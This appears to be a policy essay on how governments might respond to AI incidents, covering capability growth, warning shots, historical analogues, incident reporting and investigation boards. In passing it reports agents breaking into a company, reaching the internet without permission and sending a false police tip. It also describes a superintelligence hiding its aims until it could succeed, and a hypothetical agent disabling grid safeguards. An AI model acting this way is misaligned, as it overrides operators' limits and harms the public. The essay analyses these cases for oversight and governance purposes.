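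Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time of this horizon at four months. If that rate holds, the horizon would double seven times, growing by a factor of 128, in 28 months, the time between the paper on the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol. If a treaty on AI took as long after an accident, a model that could do two days' work at the time of the accident would have successors that could do about a year's work when governments signed the treaty.

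This result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the group's original data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

| Policy response | Response lag | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions | 5 months | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| EU ban after the Grok scandal | About 7 months | 3.4 times | 2 times |
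| Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | 19 times | 5.4 times |
| EU AI Act after ChatGPT | 18 months | 23 times | 5.9 times |
| Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 128 times | 16 times |

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. A plausible error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Even so, if the true doubling time is 10% longer or shorter than four months, horizons would grow by a factor of about 80 or 220 over 28 months, instead of 128.

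The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. In its January set, METR had actual human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

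Most of METR's tasks involve software and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate how long a research task AI can manage, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly supports him. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That implies a horizon of a few hours at most, whereas METR had for months been measuring horizons of 16 hours or more.

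But progress on OpenAI's real tasks has been fast too. In March its agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they were completing 35% of tasks twice as long. At that modest reliability, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% reliability, which matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

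Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the work of building AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. METR found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning about the cause from the public version, so outsiders can't check that part. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each faster cycle leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one.

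These figures don't measure risk. A model with a horizon 128 times longer is not 128 times as dangerous, because danger also depends on its goals, its safeguards and who is using it. The three AI events that have led to binding rules had little to do with long tasks. They involved ChatGPT answering questions, Character.AI's chatbot talking to a lonely teenager, and Grok altering photographs.

AI's rapid change is a greater problem for rules that describe the technology in detail. Europe's GM directive fitted gene editing badly, and an AI law could become outdated within a year. Regular reviews like the Montreal Protocol's would partly solve this problem.

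### The first serious failure might be the last

Most disasters leave survivors who can pass laws, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that turned against people would leave none. *Will there be warning shots?* states, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, an AI capable of killing everyone could also wait until it was sure to succeed, and it would hide its aims until then.

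If a disaster caused by the most dangerous AI systems would leave no survivors, any AI disaster that people survive will come from a much weaker system, and people may then fix the wrong problem. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, companies could argue that terrorists were the danger and that defending against them required building better AI quickly. Or they could say that a smarter model would have recognized what the terrorist was doing and refused to help.

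The main reply is that AI's abilities are very uneven, so some systems will probably try something dangerous before they are good enough to succeed. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, says the old assumption that no such failures would happen "looks weaker than it used to". OpenAI's agents, for example, were skilled enough to break into another company but did so because they had misunderstood a test.

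This reply is persuasive about weak systems but much less so about strong ones. People only know about AI misbehaviour that somebody noticed. A system that hid its aims well would be missing from the record, just as forgotten accidents are missing from lists of famous ones. The failures so far therefore show that warnings can come early, but they can't show that one will come before every serious danger.

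A warning could also come too late even if nobody dies immediately. Companies and governments might by then depend on AI too heavily to turn it off, or a pandemic might leave governments too busy to deal with AI while companies keep developing it. Nobody can test these claims in advance, so the evidence for them is the weakest of all, although they would matter most if true.

### Reasons AI may be easier to regulate

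The public is already worried about AI, although it has not yet caused a mass disaster. *AI populism's warning shots* claims that AI is gaining importance among American voters faster than any other issue. It also describes an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre and woke to find 13 bullet holes at his door and a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Governments sometimes act on such worries, as America did when it banned CFC sprays. But people who object to a data centre may be satisfied with cheaper electricity.

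Some AI companies are also asking for rules. OpenAI says governments should require developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call by Anthropic's chief executive for a slowdown, though Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. Oil companies were far less enthusiastic about the Oil Pollution Act. The closest precedent is DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. Like DuPont, AI companies may want rules that suit them, and publishing a few statistics would restrict OpenAI far less than a limit on what it can build.

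Another advantage is that AI agents usually leave detailed digital records. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach could read the agents' messages and work out why they had attacked. *Will there be warning shots?* is less hopeful, and contrasts AI with Apollo 1, a spacecraft that caught fire on the ground in 1967, killing three astronauts. NASA traced the fire to a probable cause in the wiring and changed the design, whereas AI companies often just retrain a misbehaving model because they can't tell what went wrong inside it. Logs help investigators find out what an agent did, but are much less help in explaining why its training made it behave that way.

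The AI researcher David Krueger has asked whether the logs from OpenAI's incidents are complete enough to support firm conclusions, and whether anyone or anything could have altered them. He also objects that OpenAI relied heavily on AI in its investigations. When somebody runs an open model privately, investigators may not be able to get any logs.

Krueger is nevertheless optimistic that governments could act without a disaster. He thinks people compare AI with the wrong events. Politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting because their own lives were not at risk, but a single AI disaster could kill them along with everyone else. If they understood that, he argues, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war. He points out that governments recognised how destructive nuclear weapons could be before anyone had exploded one.

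This argument depends on leaders believing that the danger is real, and Trump has called it a hoax. Leaders who do believe it may respond by trying to build the technology first, as several governments did with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes how governments seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body after the Second World War. Fear led them to consider this plan, but the United States and the Soviet Union still did not trust each other, and the Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, apparently because it would have preserved America's lead.

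### Which technologies to compare AI with

Krueger's complaint about bad comparisons raises the wider question of which reference class to use, meaning the set of past cases that people consider similar enough to predict a new one. Nuclear accidents and oil spills are one possible reference class. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, instead compares AI with four technologies.

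| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is the most useful for AI. Governments never managed to keep nuclear knowledge secret, but they could track uranium, weapons tests and missiles, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than American officials feared in the 1960s. Encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, is mostly mathematics and software. The United States restricted its export for years, but people abroad who really wanted strong encryption got it anyway, and American software companies lost business to foreign rivals.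 The government largely gave up the controls around 2000, but the weakened versions made for export left security flaws that people were still finding in 2023.

Genetic engineering is a more encouraging case. In the 1970s scientists paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms, although no accident had happened. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety rules, which the American government then adopted in its guidelines. Vermeer thinks this worked because a fairly small group of researchers agreed about the risks. Researchers had no such agreement about AI when campaigners called for a pause in 2023, and companies ignored the call. Even in genetics the arrangement had limits. In 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have produced the first gene-edited babies, against his country's rules. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science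 and Technology, goes further and concludes from biotechnology and other cases that experts policing themselves is never enough.

Vermeer compares AI with several earlier technologies and concludes that it "is like all these examples, and none of them." If dangerous AI needs scarce equipment, he thinks rules like those for nuclear technology could work. If AI turns out to pose little risk, governments could leave most decisions to the industry, as they did with the internet. If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, he prefers something closer to the approach taken with genetic engineering and warns against repeating the fight over encryption.

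Different stages of the same AI model probably resemble different technologies. While a company is training a frontier model, it depends on huge data centres full of specialised chips, which a government can find and inspect much as it would a nuclear plant. Once somebody publishes a model with the same abilities, its weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, though running a very large model still requires expensive computers. At the rates Raschka and Barry measured, the change from the first stage to the second takes roughly three to seven months. Among the historical cases, only the Chernobyl conventions and the German reactor closures came that quickly.

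## Preparing policy before the next event

The Chernobyl conventions and the German reactor closures came quickly because governments could draw on earlier texts or an earlier law. People who expect AI to follow a similar course want to draft such texts and laws now, before an accident creates pressure to act quickly.

### Having the text ready

American officials have already shown how much preparing early can help. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic disclosed this on October 9, 2026, and a week later three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The agencies had a head start because a 2025 White House plan had asked for the work, and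 Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, were already outlining the problem in May at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the three agencies.

Binding rules are harder. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took their time writing it. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on LessWrong, they spent seven weeks revising a broader bill. They kept core provisions such as audits and incident reports, and dropped sections on jobs and research that may have been there to win votes. The Act still hadn't passed by early December.

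In the historical cases, having a draft ready affected what a law contained more than how soon it passed. The Oil Pollution Act took seventeen months to pass even though a draft already existed, while the Patriot Act passed within weeks but mostly did not address the failures behind the September 11 attacks. Supporters of AI rules therefore have good reason to draft bills for several kinds of events, since a bill about rogue agents would do little about a virus that someone designed with AI.

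Prepared proposals also need sponsors in both parties, because one election can remove half of the sponsors. A short amendment may be more useful than a complete act. The EU banned sexualised AI images within seven months by adding the ban to a package that lawmakers were already debating, and the US Congress could add an AI amendment to its annual defence bill in the same way.

### Finding out what happened

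American aviation mostly keeps learning from mistakes separate from punishing them, partly because of an accident in 1974. That December, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

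In 1976 the U.S. government set up a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an honest mistake, but not for accidents or crimes.

After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and can demand documents and testimony. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and records. The board usually publishes the basic facts within about a month and takes a year or more to explain the cause. It can recommend new rules but can't impose them, so it has less reason than a regulator to defend the existing ones.

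In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems are designed for both learning and punishment. People who fear a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others.

AI has nothing comparable. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research group GovAI, notes that the Hugging Face breach did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to state officials. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI wants developers to report near misses and incidents during internal testing, and to preserve the data investigators would need.

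In October the White House said that AI companies must disclose incidents, but its statement named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). NIST guidance published that month defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set, whether or not they affect anyone else. It defines a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, weeks before the breach, would probably have counted as one or the other.

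Reporting deadlines won't help if nobody notices the incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Hoefer reports that the company detected it only in late September. A deadline that starts at discovery also does nothing to encourage companies to look for incidents.

Several people want an investigator like the NTSB. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed one in September. It would open a case only after defined triggers, stick to that incident and protect some confidential information, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Senator Ed Markey has since introduced a bill for a five-member board with subpoena power but no power to regulate. The board would publish its findings and collect anonymous reports of near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.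 It would focus on federal systems and critical infrastructure, so it might not cover another attack on a company like Hugging Face.

Whoever designs any of these systems has to decide how much protection to offer in return for candour, because a plaintiff can use the same frank report that helps engineers understand a failure to show what the company knew and when. In November officials on the White House task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News. A broad limit would weaken liability as one of the few pressures on AI companies. The aviation rule suggests a narrower bargain, in which a company that promptly reports a near miss escapes punishment for it but remains liable for real harm.

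*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, may also let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. The nuclear industry set up one, INPO, but it worked alongside a regulator that could shut down a reactor, while no American agency licenses AI models.

Investigations have helped shape policy after past events, but their influence has been limited. It was easier to respond to Tuskegee and Chernobyl than to COVID-19 because the facts were undisputed. However, after the Three Mile Island accident, Congress never adopted the Kemeny Commission's plan to replace the NRC's commissioners.

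The stronger reason to start now is that reporting systems take years to build. In 2022, a year after the Colonial Pipeline attack, Congress required companies in critical industries to report cyberattacks. The responsible agency proposed detailed rules in April 2024. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, those rules went to the White House for final review only in October 2026. If Congress passed a similar law for AI after an accident, companies might not have to report anything until several more generations of models had come out.

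### Rules that expire or change

Europe's directive on genetically modified organisms fitted gene editing badly and took years to amend. An expiry clause can help protect against repeating that mistake, because the law lapses unless legislators vote to renew it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows how an expiry clause gives bargaining power to anyone who can block renewal. The law protects companies from legal liability when they share warnings about hackers, and Congress wrote it to expire after ten years. It has lapsed twice and was due to expire again on December 11, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The White House and industry want a lasting renewal. But Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term version include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing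 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Uncertainty about whether a law will be renewed causes problems even while the law is in force. Thirty-five business associations told Congress in November that companies share warnings quickly only when they are sure of their legal position, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If an AI safety rule were due to expire, a company could also delay compliance or prolong a court case in the hope that the rule would lapse first.

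A scheduled review avoids this because the rule stays in force while officials reconsider it, as under the Montreal Protocol. But a bad rule also stays in force if the reviewers do nothing.

Legislators can also write rules that tighten or loosen as the evidence changes. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules that are based on what models can do and that, in its policy chief's words, would "evolve as the technology does" (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). In an opinion piece for Common Dreams, Gleb Tsipursky proposes regulating agents by what they have permission to do. An assistant that summarises memos would face few rules, while one that can run code or spend money would need tight limits and human approval for important actions. Officials can check an agent's permissions more easily than its intelligence. But OpenAI's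 agents reached the internet without permission, so the rules would also have to require tests of whether the limits hold.

Rules that keep changing are harder for companies to plan around, and they require someone competent to judge the evidence. The US federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its staff now report informally to the White House. An agency in that position could loosen a rule for political reasons and claim that the evidence justified it.

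### Fear of too much regulation, and of too little

Some people who most want to prevent an AI disaster also worry about how governments would respond to one. The Just Security article comparing AI with nuclear power argues that one large accident could turn the public against AI, and that blanket restrictions might then delay new medicines and let China take the lead. It recommends a central system for reporting incidents, more technical expertise in government, and response plans that agencies and companies agree on beforehand.

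The article's figures on reactor construction are doubtful, but Europe's GM rules and the slowdown in reactor building after Chernobyl make the fear reasonable. However, AI's economic importance would make blanket restrictions harder to impose.

Others fear that governments will leave weak voluntary rules in place until a disaster happens. This describes the United States in 2026 fairly well. Clayton says that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", but according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, his task force had 120 days from October 4 to recommend what that role should involve. The companies have signed an accord that nobody can enforce, and it may make a law less likely, since politicians can point to it as proof that they have acted.

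So far the second fear has more evidence behind it, at least in Washington. A serious accident could change that within weeks. People on both sides can support reporting and investigation, because crude rules are more likely when nobody knows what went wrong. They still disagree about whether governments should wait for something terrible to happen before limiting what companies build.

### Should anyone count on a disaster?

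Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, objects to the hope that a small disaster will win people over. She thinks this hope is callous, since the point of the work is to prevent disasters. She also thinks a disaster would achieve little unless people already had a way to make sense of it.

Her example is an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has calculated that their deaths would reduce suffering and costs. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating end-of-life care instead.

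Elmore says an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was a warning to her because she knew enough linguistics to be shocked by it, and she left her job to work on AI. She suggests teaching people a general way of thinking about the danger, because nobody can predict which accident will come first.

The campaign against GM crops supports Elmore's argument, since activists had been organising for a decade before their opportunity came. California's chatbot law is a counterexample. It passed within a year of Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, and voters didn't need to be taught why his death mattered. Elmore's argument is strongest for unfamiliar dangers, such as an AI system that acts outside its instructions.

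Other people who work on AI safety think preparing for such events is neglected and deserves its own funding. Governments often act only after something has failed, and their response could be good or bad, so a little planning might make a large difference. Campaigners could have proposals ready, get to know officials, and save their credibility for when people are listening. They could also commit in advance to what they would treat as serious evidence, which would make it harder to explain an incident away later.

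Elmore agrees with much of this practical advice but says it depends on slow, tedious persuasion. The disagreement is mostly about how to divide people's time. But the planners' approach is risky, because a group that has spent years preparing for an accident will be tempted to exaggerate a minor one, and would then have less credibility when a major one came.

### A four-day power failure

Suppose that in 2027 an electricity company uses an AI agent to manage maintenance across its network. The company has told the agent to reduce short interruptions, so during a heatwave the agent disables some protective equipment that has been causing them. Power lines fail one after another, six million people lose electricity for four days, and some of them die.

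Finding the cause of a blackout is hard even when AI isn't involved. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Canadian officials first blamed lightning in New York and then a fire at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Three months later investigators reported that power lines in Ohio had touched overgrown trees while a software fault kept control-room alarms silent. Experts had recommended mandatory reliability standards since the 1990s, but Congress did not make them mandatory until 2005.

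Existing investigators could work out which lines failed in 2027, but they would also need the AI developer's records. The new rule on cyberattacks might not help. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* explains that the rule covers energy companies, but only when something endangers a computer system "without lawful authority". The company had given its agent authority, so lawyers could argue for weeks over whether that phrase applies. The NIST guidance covers unauthorised control of physical equipment, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but it is voluntary and mainly concerns training and testing.

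| | First month without preparation | First month with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The electricity company blames the heat. The developer replaces the model, and old logs disappear. | Both companies preserve the model and its logs, report within 72 hours, and warn other users of the agent. |
| Investigators | Several agencies request the same records, but none has clear power over the developer. Rumours of a foreign attack spread. | One board demands the records, reruns the model in a copy of the network, and publishes the basic facts by day 30. |
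| Legislators | Members promote the bills they already have, including a ban on AI in all essential services. | Committees fit a drafted bill to the board's findings. Under an earlier law, regulators restrict similar agents for 90 days. |

The 90-day restriction would need careful limits. Other electricity companies might be using agents to find faults and send out repair crews, and switching those off could prolong the blackout. A rule covering only agents that control protective equipment would do less damage.

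Preparation wouldn't settle everything in a month. The board could show what the agent did long before it could explain why training had produced that behaviour, and the industry could still fight the final bill. The board might also find that the heat and old equipment would have caused the blackout anyway, which would weaken the argument for a new AI law even if a bill were ready.
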